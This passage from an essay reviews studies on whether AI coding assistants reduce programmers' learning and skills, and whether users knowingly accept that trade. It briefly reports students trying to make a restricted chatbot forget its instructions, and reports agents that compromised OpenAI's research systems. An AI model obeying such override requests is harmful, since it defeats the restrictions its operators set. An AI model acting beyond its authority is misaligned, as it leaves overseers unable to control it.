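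Shen and Tamkin paid everyone a flat $150, and few participants would have expected to need Trio again. A developer who has to use a library the next morning has more reason to read the chatbot's explanation. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and nobody knows how well it predicts what a person can do months later. The researchers did check screen recordings to make sure the unaided group followed the rules, because in two early pilots at least a quarter of the people told not to use AI had used it anyway.

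People using the chatbot had to write a question, wait for the answer and put the code in place. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because they leave even less for the programmer to do. This is plausible, but their trial did not test one.

### Six ways of using the chatbot

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups according to how they had worked.

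| What people did | Average time | Average quiz score | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 min | 86% | 2 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 24 min | 68% | 3 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 22 min | 65% | 7 |
| Had the AI write all the code | 19.5 min | 39% | 4 |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 22 min | 35% | 4 |
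| Asked the AI again and again to check or fix their code | 31 min | 24% | 4 |

The groups include 24 of the 26 people who had AI. The 12 in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the unaided group, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. On these figures, about half of the people with AI learned as much as those without it, and the rest account for the whole gap between the AI and unaided groups. Having AI write the code did not always go with a low score, since the two people who then asked questions about it did best. Typing out the AI's code by hand took longer than pasting it and made no notable difference to scores.

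The groups are far too small to show that a junior who asks for explanations will lose nothing. The published results imply that individual scores had a spread of about 21 percentage points. If people within each group varied that much, the average of two people would typically be off by about 15 points, and the average of four by about 10.

Participants also chose how to use the chatbot. A programmer who partly understands asynchronous programming can ask a good question about it, but one who is lost may only be able to paste in one error message after another. In that case, confusion would explain both the repeated requests for fixes and the score of 24%, and using the chatbot differently might not have helped. Anthropic says that the analysis does not establish a causal link, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* also treats the comparison as descriptive.

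The fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest how misleading such groups can be. In the second experiment, 37 people who had an AI assistant said they had not used it. They did the problems by themselves, like the group without an assistant, yet they scored 89% on the final test and the unaided group scored 77%. The AI can hardly have taught them anything, so they were probably better at fractions or more interested in them from the start. The pretest had not picked this up, perhaps because it had only three easy problems. Similar differences could explain the results of the six groups of programmers. To find out whether asking for explanations protects learning, researchers would have to randomly assign some programmers to ask for them.

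### What students remembered two days later

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) ran a similar experiment with real beginners. They gave computer science students at the University of New South Wales half an hour to solve three short problems in C. One group could use ChatGPT, and the other could use Google with its AI features switched off. They assigned students to the groups mostly at random, while keeping the balance of men and women similar. They analysed 55 of the 59 students, leaving out three who never reached the last problem and one who had ChatGPT but did not use it.

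The students with ChatGPT wrote better programs, scoring 89% against 69% for the others. All the students then answered ten questions about the problems without looking at their code. Those who had used ChatGPT scored 41%, against 53% for the others. Two days later they answered the same questions and scored 39% against 52%. The effect sizes, 0.71 and 0.77, are close to the one in the Trio experiment. The gap did not grow significantly over the two days, which suggests that the ChatGPT users learned less during the session and did not forget any faster afterwards.

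For one question, students had to write down a line of the code they had just submitted. Of those who had worked without AI, 85% did so accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT users. After two days, 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users could not recall any line, compared with one of the 26 others. The ChatGPT users considered about 45% of their code to be their own work, and the others about 81%. Judged by their programs alone, the ChatGPT users would have seemed to have learned more.

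These results are stronger evidence about comprehension than about skill. Some of the questions covered general programming concepts, but others covered details of particular solutions, which a student can forget and still be able to write the next program. In a code review, a junior developer like these students would be less able to answer questions about code ChatGPT wrote for her than about code she had written herself, even on the same afternoon.

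The ChatGPT users also finished sooner, in about 16 minutes compared with about 24 for the others. On the last and hardest problem, they took roughly six minutes and the others eleven. People tend to remember more of what they have spent longer on, so ChatGPT may have lowered recall simply by shortening the work. Bergh and Vassar reasonably did not adjust their results for time, because the time saved was itself an effect of ChatGPT and adjusting for it would have removed part of what they wanted to measure. But without that adjustment, they can't tell whether the students who used ChatGPT remembered less because they spent fewer minutes on the code or because they thought less in each minute.

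If only time is responsible, a student could use the eight minutes she saved to study her program and perhaps catch up. If ChatGPT users think less about the task, spending longer on it won't help much. Time alone is unlikely to explain the result of the Trio experiment, because the two groups took almost equally long, although the AI users spent less of that time writing code. Both experiments also let people choose how to use AI. About half of the ChatGPT users in Sydney pasted in the problem and accepted the solution, while the rest wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it.

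### Giving up sooner

Debugging takes persistence as well as knowledge of the language. None of the coding experiments measured persistence directly, but Liu and colleagues measured it in fraction and reading tasks by counting how often people skipped problems.

Their reading experiment gave the clearest result. People answered five questions on short texts, with or without an AI assistant, and then three more without one. On the last three, those who had used AI got 76% right and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% for the others. The researchers counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the text in that time. In the second fraction experiment, the overall difference in skipping was not significant, but the people who had mainly asked the AI for answers skipped 13% of questions, compared with 7% for the unaided group.

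Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. People who get answers in seconds may start to feel that any problem should take seconds, so working alone seems harder than it used to. They also don't find out what they can do by themselves, and may then give up on problems they could have solved. The experiments did not test either explanation. People may also just have been annoyed at losing a helpful tool. They could skip problems without losing money, because their pay did not depend on their answers.

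A developer at work can't skip a bug that stops customers from paying, but she can hand it to an agent. A loss of patience would therefore probably show up as more delegation rather than as unfinished work, which would fit the view that each act of delegation makes the next more likely. However, the researchers tested people immediately after taking the AI away, and the effect could be gone an hour later.

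The participants were adults who had learned fractions at school, and fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget them. Their lower scores are more likely to reflect less practice or effort that day than the loss of an ability.

### Courses that last for weeks

The results are less worrying in studies that follow students through a course. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser et al., 2026) combined ten studies with a total of 1,069 programming students. On average, students who had used AI did slightly better in exams, but the difference was not statistically significant (Hedges' g = 0.14, with a plausible range from −0.18 to 0.47). Hedges' g expresses the difference in standard deviations, with a small correction for small samples.

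That average mixes two kinds of exam. Students who had learned with AI did much better than the others on exams that allowed AI (g = 0.76), but about the same on exams that didn't (g = −0.06, with a range from −0.36 to 0.24). The exams without AI are the better guide to what the students had learned, and on average they show neither a clear benefit nor a clear harm. A loss as large as that in the Trio experiment, which would be about −0.74 on this scale, is well outside the range for the average on these exams.

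There are several possible reasons for the difference. A course gives students many other chances to practise and a teacher to ask, so they may pick up in the next exercise what they missed in the last. A quiz about the last hour's work can detect gaps that a general exam would not. The design of the studies could also hide a real loss. Only four of the ten were experiments, and researchers often did not check how much the students used AI. If many students in the comparison groups used ChatGPT at home, the groups would have scored similarly whatever its effect.

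The results of the ten studies also varied far more than chance would explain. AI may have helped students in some courses and harmed them in others, and an average near zero would hide both effects. Maier and colleagues found no sign that course length made a difference, but only three of the studies lasted longer than ten weeks. All the participants were in school or at university, so the results may not hold for junior developers at a firm, where learning is only a by-product of the work.

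Randomised trials have had mixed results on whether using AI leads to a loss of skill. Bergh and Vassar describe an early trial in which beginners learning Python did better on their exercises with AI, then showed no significant difference from the other beginners in tests immediately afterwards and a week later. By contrast, Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework later did worse than those who had not. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) lists two larger trials on coding, with 176 and 275 participants, both followed by a test without AI.

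*When the Scaffold Stays On* compared how cohorts of learners practise and found differences consistent with AI use. Its tests rule out some other explanations, such as a difference in existing skill, but do not establish that AI caused the change.

The short experiments are still good evidence that people take in less of a piece of work when AI does it for them. It is much less certain that many such gaps in understanding make someone a less able programmer, and the course studies give reason to doubt that they always do.

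### Skills never formed and skills lost

All of the coding experiments deal with things people had not yet learned. People can also lose skills they already have, but detecting that takes a different kind of study. Researchers can compare a person's current skill with her own earlier results, provided that somebody tested her before she began to use AI, whereas for a skill that never formed they must compare her with similar people who learned without AI.

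Failing to learn a skill is not always a loss that matters to the person. Shen and Tamkin cite a study of management consultants with no technical background, who could do data-science tasks with AI but not after they lost access to it. Those who never meant to become data scientists lost nothing by not learning the skills. A junior developer's case is different because she took the job to become a programmer, and her employer presumably expects her to become one.

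The best-known evidence of a skill lost to AI comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark anything suspicious on the video during the procedure. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had started to use such software in some procedures. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study looked only at procedures done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

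A fall of six percentage points in three months would be serious, because missed adenomas can lead to deaths. But the study compared two periods without randomly assigning anyone, and the season and the patients differed between them. For example, the doctors may have started using the AI for the patients they were most worried about. They would then have found fewer adenomas in the procedures without AI, even if they were as good at spotting them as before. The plausible range for the fall is also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 points. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the result an early signal, and its search found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill in this way.

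A more recent study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

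| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, their results did not differ significantly from their original results, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. This suggests that they neither learned from the AI nor lost skill by using it. For the experienced doctors, none of the changes was statistically significant.

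The Norwegian study is larger, but it does not simply overturn the Polish one. The experienced doctors in Norway found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much, and people are unlikely to lose a skill they keep using. The less experienced doctors were still improving with practice, which could have masked a loss, and three of the seven did 25 procedures or fewer in the final phase. Like the Polish study, the Norwegian one compared successive periods and had no group of doctors who worked without AI throughout.

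Neither result carries over easily to programming. A doctor who uses the software still guides the camera and watches the screen, and the AI only points things out. A coding agent finds the fault and repairs it, so a developer who relies on one gets less practice than these doctors did, and her skills could fade faster. But a developer who reads the agent's changes carefully still practises reading code, which may preserve some of what she knows.

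### Programmers with years of experience

The evidence that AI erodes experienced programmers' skills is weak. Most of Shen and Tamkin's participants had coded for years, but the quiz tested what they had just learned about Trio, not whether they had become worse at Python. METR's trial measured how fast experienced developers worked with AI, not how well they could work without it afterwards. Maier and colleagues note that researchers have yet to study over time whether experienced developers lose skills.

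The remaining evidence is mostly developers' own reports. Many developers in the Adaptavist survey said they learn less through hands-on coding, but they were describing how they work, and nobody tested their ability. A senior developer who feels rusty may have lost skill, or she may be as fast as she was five years ago and feel slow because she compares herself with an agent that answers in seconds. Nobody can tell which without an earlier test of her skill.

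None of these experiments measured how fast programmers relearn skills they have lost. That matters for the argument that people will become unable to stop using AI, because in Lambiotte's model, whether a population can go back depends partly on how fast people relearn. A developer with twenty years' experience whose debugging skills have weakened might need months of debugging by hand to recover them, or only a week. A junior who never learned to debug would have to start from the beginning.

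A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could have experienced developers find a set of bugs without AI, randomly assign who uses agents for the next year, and then test everyone on a new set of equal difficulty. A third test after a month of unaided work would show how quickly any lost skill returns. METR's trouble with recruiting suggests that it would be hard to find people for the comparison group, because they would have to give up agents for a year.

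## Whether users notice the loss and choose the tool anyway

Developers can accept a loss of skill for convenience only if they know about it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) measured how well 54 computer science students understood code they had made with AI, how well they thought they understood it, and which tool they would like to use next.

### Students who understood less and preferred the agent

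The students attended two American colleges and had coded for a little over five years on average. Each had up to 50 minutes to build a web page for "zic-zac-zoe", a variant of tic-tac-toe. Players place two symbols per turn on a board of 25 squares and win by filling a row or a column.

Balepur and colleagues randomly gave half of the students a coding agent, which edited their files, showed them each change to accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The other half got a chatbot that could not see their code. It would explain syntax with a few generic lines, but would not write parts of the game or look for mistakes in code students pasted in, so these students had to write most of the game themselves.

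The researchers didn't tell the students that a test would follow. After handing in the game, the students answered up to 12 questions about their own code and could see only any short excerpts included in the questions. Because each student's program was different, a language model wrote the questions from that student's files, and the researchers checked samples of them.

| What the question asked | Agent group | Chatbot group |
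|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

The agent group finished sooner and their games met more of the requirements, but they understood their code less well (Cohen's d above 0.80). They did worst at recognising their own code, a task where guessing would score 50%. They were as good as the others at predicting the effect of a change, perhaps because those questions were too easy, or because people can learn how a page behaves without learning the code behind it.

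The students then had 20 minutes to add another way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone now had the restricted chatbot, so the agent users had to work on code that the agent had largely written. The two groups did about equally well. A simplified statistical model suggests that better starting code was worth about 18 percentage points to the agent group, and that weaker understanding took away about 20. Another 6 or 7 points in their favour came from neither, which leaves

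17.7 − 20.4 + 6.5 = 3.8 points,

a difference that chance could easily produce. The separate figures are rough, because the researchers did not assign good code or good understanding at random. But if they are about right, an agent user could finish the second task as well as anyone else and see no sign in her result that she had understood less.

The students apparently had some sense of it anyway. Right after handing in the game, they rated statements from 1 to 5. The chatbot group gave "I understand how my code works" an average of 4.2, and the agent group rated their understanding lower. Across both groups, students who thought they understood their code tended to score higher on the questions. In written comments, one agent user said "I didn't have to think at all". Another rarely reviewed the agent's changes, despite knowing this would be "detrimental in the long run".

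Both groups nevertheless preferred the agent to the chatbot for new tasks. The chatbot group rated the agent 3.9 on average, the chatbot 2.7 and working without AI 1.9. These students had not used the agent in the experiment, but rated it well above the chatbot, which had left them with a better grasp of their code. The option to switch between the agent and the chatbot got 4.1.

### How much the students' preference shows

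The students were choosing between an agent and an unusually unhelpful chatbot, which one of them called "totally useless". An ordinary chatbot would have written whole functions and looked for mistakes, and the students might have liked it nearly as much as the agent. They might also have liked a tool that taught them well. Their ratings show only that they did not want this particular chatbot, not that they did not care about understanding.

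The students also had little at stake. They received course credit for taking part, and many would have known that the credit did not depend on how much they learned. They presumably never needed the game again, so they would lose little by forgetting how it worked, and preferring the faster tool made sense. The junior developer, however, has to work with her shop's basket page for years.

The students only stated a preference, and they were told on the form that it would not affect which tool they got. They also stated it before the second task, in which they had to extend the code without the agent. Only 16% said afterwards that they had expected such a task. Students who struggled with it might have rated the agent lower if asked afterwards, though nothing in the results suggests that many would have.

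The popularity of switching is hard to interpret. A student who wanted to learn some things by hand and delegate the rest would choose it, but one who planned to use the agent every time would lose nothing by also having the chatbot available. In the chatbot group, the ratings for switching and for the agent alone were also too close to tell apart with 27 people.

The evidence that users notice the loss is also limited. Students who used the agent rated their understanding lower than a different group of students rated theirs, but nobody asked them whether the agent was the reason, or how well they would have understood the game if they had written it themselves. They were also rating their understanding of code they had handed in minutes before, which is easier to judge than a skill they never developed. With the agent, students who knew little about web programming produced games as good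 as those of students who knew a lot, so beginners could not tell from their games what they had yet to learn.

### An informed choice, a misjudged one or a regretted habit

Someone who uses AI despite losing skill or control may understand the trade and be willing to make it again. She may be making a trade she would refuse if she knew how much she was gaining and losing. Or she may think the trade is bad and make it anyway out of habit. Different things would make her stop in each case.

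| Reading | What she believes | What is true | What would change her behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed choice | The gain is larger than the loss | The same | A better tool, or a larger loss |
| Misjudged choice | The gain is larger than the loss | The loss is larger than the gain | Accurate information |
| Regretted habit | The loss is larger than the gain | Usually the same | Help with keeping to a limit |

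The zic-zac-zoe students fit the first row best. They had a fair idea of how well they understood their code, and the loss mattered little to them. The student who rarely reviewed the agent's changes is closer to the last row, if that student cared about "the long run".

A person who knows exactly what she is losing can still misjudge a trade if she is wrong about the gain. In the earlier example, a junior expects to save 200 hours by giving the agent 100 bugs. That looks worthwhile if she expects to lose 120 hours by never learning to debug. But if the agent saves her only half an hour per bug, she saves 50 hours and would have been better off learning to debug.

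### Developers who were slower and thought they were faster

Experienced developers made a mistake of this kind in METR's trial, in which AI slowed them down. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers predicted how long each of the 246 tasks would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the coding tool Cursor with models that were among the best in early 2025.

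Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI. On average, the developers expected it to take 76 minutes with AI, but it took 119. After the trial, they estimated that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes. They thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and using the tools for weeks had hardly changed their estimate. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting 61 minutes and machine-learning researchers 62.

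The developers could usually tell which tasks would take longer, with or without AI. But they misjudged the difference that AI made, which nobody can observe directly because a developer does each task only once. A developer who spends 119 minutes fixing a bug with AI never finds out that it would have taken her 100 by hand. With about 15 tasks per developer, all of different lengths, a slowdown of a fifth is easy to miss, even for someone who writes down her times, as these developers did.

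Screen recordings show where some of the time went. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output or doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the tool's suggestions. One developer said he had wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he threw the changes away and did it himself.

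The developers may also have kept using AI during the trial because they were trading speed for ease. One said that the work "felt like less effort" with AI, and another that he "didn't really think about some of the problems", though a third noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that mistaken beliefs about speed fully explain this, and they are probably right that the tool offered something else. But most of the developers presumably still believed that AI made them faster. If they had known that it slowed them down and kept using it because it was pleasant, that would have been good evidence that they knowingly traded output for comfort.

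The trial covered only developers who knew their large, mature projects extremely well, which left AI less to add. The tools have also improved a great deal since then.

Other people make a similar mistake on much smaller tasks. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three experiments with 2,691 American adults, who did tasks such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a short thank-you note. People expected a chatbot to save them about 56 seconds per task. It saved about 7, a difference that was not statistically significant. They predicted fairly accurately how long they would take alone (99 seconds, against an actual 94), but they expected to need 43 seconds with the chatbot and needed 86. On the easier half of the tasks, the chatbot made them ten seconds slower, because writing the question took longer than answering it themselves.

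The chatbot did save them effort, though less than others had predicted. People assigned to use it rated the tasks as 0.62 points less demanding on a seven-point scale, while the prediction was 0.90. That supports the idea that people get some real comfort from AI even when it saves no time. In another of the experiments, people could choose whether to use the chatbot, and those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who did not. This may be because the people who chose it were those who found the tasks hard.

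Both studies support the view that users misjudge the trade, but mainly by showing that they misjudge how much time they save. A developer who overestimates that time could still be right to delegate if she values the ease enough. Accurate information does not always change what people do. The parents who read that AI had harmed students' test results were still willing to pay almost as much for it.

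### Developers who would not give it up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It had trouble measuring the effect of AI because many developers did not want to work without AI. METR published the results in February 2026 and warned that they are unreliable (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
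| 16 in the first trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same developers in the second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers in the second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer estimates are consistent with AI making no difference. METR thinks AI probably did speed these developers up, and by more than the table shows, because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI helped most. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed," he wrote. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed.

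If METR is right, the developers' belief that AI makes them faster was wrong in early 2025 and had become true a year later. But METR's argument relies partly on the developers' expectations, since they held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. Developers' mistake about their speed in the first trial is a good reason not to assume that they could tell which tasks those were.

These refusals are closer to a revealed preference than anything in the student experiment. Unlike people in the control premium experiments, who gave up money to keep control, these developers gave up paid work to keep their AI. But METR paid $150 an hour in the first trial and $50 in the second, which could explain some of the reluctance. Consider the task that needs two hours with AI and 20 without. If the developer could earn $100 an hour elsewhere (an invented figure), spending the 18 extra hours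 on the task would leave him $900 better off than other work at the old rate (18 × $50), but $900 worse off at the new one. He would hold back the task after the pay cut even if he felt no differently about AI.

METR accepts that the pay cut probably contributed but thinks that higher expectations of AI mattered more. After the first trial, for example, a developer who had earned $150 an hour said that he was unlikely to take part again because he did not want to do half of his work without AI. But he is only one person, and METR changed the pay and the tools at about the same time, so its data cannot separate their effects.

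The refusals can be read in more than one way. If a developer is right that a task would take him ten times as long by hand, and he doesn't need the practice, then holding it back is an informed choice. Another developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Neither remark suggests regret. The second developer may also be describing a large time saving, or he may have formed a habit that makes ordinary work seem unbearable. If he was typical of the group, he had about ten years of experience and had presumably once found such work normal.

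### People who used AI when they had agreed not to

Some participants in experiments use AI even after researchers tell them not to. In the first pilot of Shen and Tamkin's Python library study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next pilot 25% did. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, five of the 27 students given a chatbot that would not write the game tried to get round its restrictions, for example by telling it to forget its instructions.

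This is evidence of what people did, so it avoids the usual problem with asking them what they want. But it shows little about whether people would give up a skill they value. Someone who does not expect to need the library again loses nothing she values by finishing quickly. The rule-breakers may have made an informed choice, even though it was dishonest.

Developers with more at stake broke the rules less often. In METR's first trial, Becker and colleagues found AI use in only three of 54 recordings of tasks where it was not allowed, and at least one of those cases looked accidental. These developers were working on their own projects for $150 an hour and knew METR was recording their screens. Any of these differences could explain the lower rate. This at least suggests that experienced developers could work without AI in early 2025 when they had agreed to and were well paid, which would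 be surprising if using AI had become a habit they found hard to break.

Rule-breaking also hides some of the loss that researchers are trying to measure. Suppose AI lowers quiz scores by 16 points, and a quarter of the group told not to use AI secretly uses it and learns as little as the group allowed to use it. The first group's average falls by 4 points, so the researchers measure a gap of 12 points instead of 16. Secret use in the course studies could have hidden a loss in the same way.

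### Using a tool every day without quite trusting it

The best sign that developers regret their habit of using AI would be that working developers notice a loss in themselves, dislike it and keep using the tools. Jahan, Alam and colleagues surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026 and interviewed 20 of them in September for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026). Of those surveyed, 93.4% used AI several times a day, but only 44.5% mostly or completely trusted its code without changes. About a quarter trusted it slightly or not at all.

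Using a tool without trusting it can be sensible. A junior developer who doubts the agent's fix can read it, and she still saves time if reading it is quicker than writing it herself. Nearly 90% of respondents said that they always or often verify AI-generated code, though some may have overstated how often they do. When asked how often they verify, 3.6% answered rarely or never, but when asked to pick their methods from a list, 10.2% chose "rarely validate".

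Some of the developers interviewed had not fully checked their code. One had generated about 65,000 lines in five days and had still not opened all the files after two weeks of review. Another had built a project with unfamiliar technology and could confirm that it worked but could not check the code. One survey respondent admitted submitting AI-generated code without review because of a deadline. This fits the view that people are pushed into relying on AI better than the view that they fail to notice what they are losing.

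When asked which problems AI-generated code had caused for people, 73.7% of respondents chose over-dependence on AI tools, 64.2% chose reduced understanding of the code, and 64.2% chose a decline in skills or problem-solving. However, they were choosing from a list of problems, and some may have been thinking of their colleagues. Almost everyone (96.4%) found AI helpful, and 64.2% also said it had significantly helped them learn new things. At least 39 of the 137 respondents, more than a quarter, must have reported both a decline in skills and significant help with learning. The same person may know more technologies than before and be worse at solving a problem alone.

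The respondents volunteered through social media and professional networks in one country, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. They also reported their own impressions, which may be as wrong as the METR developers' impressions of their speed.

One developer with one or two years' experience comes close to describing a regretted habit, telling Jahan and colleagues that "my level of human thinking has dropped a lot" and that they had become much more dependent. They also sometimes submitted AI-generated code without checking it properly. The students whom Cassee and colleagues followed in Canada gave similar accounts and expressed more shame. People seldom volunteer something so unflattering, so these accounts should be taken seriously. But an interview cannot show whether someone has tried to cut down and failed, or has mixed feelings about a trade they would still make.

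### How a habit could start

Yu and colleagues tested whether using AI leads people to use it more. In their last experiment, they randomly assigned people to do two small tasks either with a chatbot or alone. Everyone then did two more easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. Those who had started with the chatbot used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The group that started with the chatbot was also less inclined to agree that working alone had been faster, although on average it had been.

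This is the clearest evidence that using AI can lead people to use it more, because the people who started with the chatbot were chosen at random. It is consistent with a mixture of habit and misjudgement, and counts against the hope that experience alone will correct people's mistaken beliefs. Similarly, after weeks of working more slowly with AI, METR's developers still believed it had sped them up.

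The experiment measured only the next few minutes, however, and people often carry on with what they were just doing. Someone who has the chatbot open and knows where to type may use it again without much thought, and forget about it by the next day. A few seconds on a sum also matter much less than a debugging skill. Yu and colleagues did not ask participants about regret, and none reported any.

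People also seem to underestimate how much they will use AI. In the first of the three experiments, one group said they would prefer to use it for 33% of the tasks, while a second group, given a chatbot, used it for 47%. On the easier tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. Because the two groups were different people, the results don't show that any individual used AI more than they had planned. Some people also used the chatbot only to check an answer they already had, or out of curiosity. Still, a junior developer who plans to give the agent only the dull bugs may well end up giving it more. The habit interpretation fits her if she later wishes she had kept to her plan, but if she is content with what she delegated, she has merely changed her mind.

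Three of the 20 developers Jahan and colleagues interviewed at first handed unfamiliar tasks straight to AI, but later began to learn the technology before delegating. Nineteen of the 20 said they build up their own understanding first, mostly by asking the AI to explain. If the three described themselves accurately, they noticed what they were missing and acted on it. Their early delegation then looks more like a misjudged choice they corrected than a habit they could not break.

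## Whether the lost skills still matter as AI improves

Whether delegation leaves a junior developer worse off depends on what agents can do several years from now, which she has to guess. If she spends three years learning to debug by hand and agents can find every bug by then, she will have worked more slowly for those years to gain an ability she seldom uses.

### Checking what the AI wrote

Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. Most decided whether to use AI by asking if they could check the result. They gave it page layouts, routine database code and tests, and handled business rules and overall system design themselves. One participant departed from this practice and let AI write part of a financial project without understanding the client's business. The client noticed an error, and the team had to roll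 back operations.

A second AI could do some of this checking, but in one study AI reviewers raised few of the concerns that people did. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on changes to instruction files, in which developers tell coding agents how to work on a project. The AI reviewers received the full project and the same changes that people had reviewed. The best raised 3.9% of the people's 1,912 concerns, and all three together raised 6.9%. In ordinary reviews, AI commented more than people on formatting (19% of its comments, against 3% of theirs) and less on what was missing (5% against 25%).

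This scoring favours people, because it starts from their concerns and gives an AI no credit for finding a fault they overlooked. Instruction files are probably also harder for an AI to check than code, which it can run and test. The result is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary bugs than about questions like the voucher policy, where a reviewer has to judge whether a rule should exist.

AI reviewers can also find faults where people don't look. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some were impressed that the AI had read the code behind a paper, and one wrote that a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code". If the AI was right, that paper's main data were wrong. Another scientist thought an AI reviewer's criticism was correct but had not read all the code to confirm it.

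Developers have limited time to review code. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) covers 67 sources on AI coding tools, including data on more than 10,000 developers. Merged pull requests rose by 98% and review time by 91%, but the organisations delivered no more software overall. If people have to check most of what AI writes, firms will need more skilled reviewers as the amount of code grows. They can also review less, as the company that He and colleagues studied did, and accept the risk.

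Some developers also have to work without agents because their employers don't allow them, like three of the seniors whom Feng and colleagues interviewed.

### What agents still need people for

Agents already do a large share of the work. Developers in the JetBrains survey estimated that agents write nearly half of their code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Between January and July, agents generally became more successful at both short and long tasks. OpenAI says it now has a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, told the technology news site The Information that he would choose the GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks.

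Some of this work is debugging. OpenAI's researchers say agents are very good at finding faults in the company's research systems. Several teams held office hours for colleagues with failing experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. If agents do equally well at other firms, junior developers' debugging practice could lose much of its value.

But over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents produced, and people chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

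The intervention figure is a rough guide to how much agents need people. A researcher may have intervened because the agent was going wrong or because she had changed her mind about what she wanted. OpenAI used an AI system to classify the sessions and left out those with unclear outcomes. The figure also covers the whole six months, so the rate could have been much lower by the end. Intervening also takes skill. An experienced researcher may recognise a bad approach and stop the agent after ten minutes, while a novice may let it run and accept the result. A fall in interventions could therefore mean that agents had improved or that users had become worse at noticing mistakes.

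Supervisors also have to stop agents from doing things nobody asked for. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used to train models after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems.

OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A junior developer who started work in September 2026 would have eighteen months' experience by then. If OpenAI succeeds, and the system is as good at ordinary software development as at research, she would have little time to benefit from learning to debug. But this is a company's target for its own product. OpenAI also says the system would work under human supervision, so some people would still need to understand what it was doing, though perhaps far fewer than write software today.

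### How seniors learned to judge code

Those supervisors would have to learn their judgement somewhere. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six senior engineers and eight students or recent graduates in South Korea in March 2026. The seniors had at least six years' experience, at companies ranging from start-ups to large enterprises. Most of them said AI had taken over the simple coding, debugging and documentation they would once have given to juniors.

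One of them, a start-up founder, had let many of his junior engineers go in the second half of 2025. He said this had "no impact whatsoever", and that a junior could do nothing better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription. Yet he had learned the trade as a student working part-time at a large company, where he wrote code as instructed, debugged every day and tested whatever came back. He thought this kind of experience let people like him judge AI's output, and that the next generation would not be able to. He called the question of who will become the next senior a serious problem without a solution.

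His two statements are compatible. He had observed his own company for less than a year, and it may well have produced as much as before, whereas any shortage of senior developers would take years to appear and would affect many other firms too. But his opinion is the only evidence that the cuts did no harm, and a start-up might not yet have noticed that some work was not being done.

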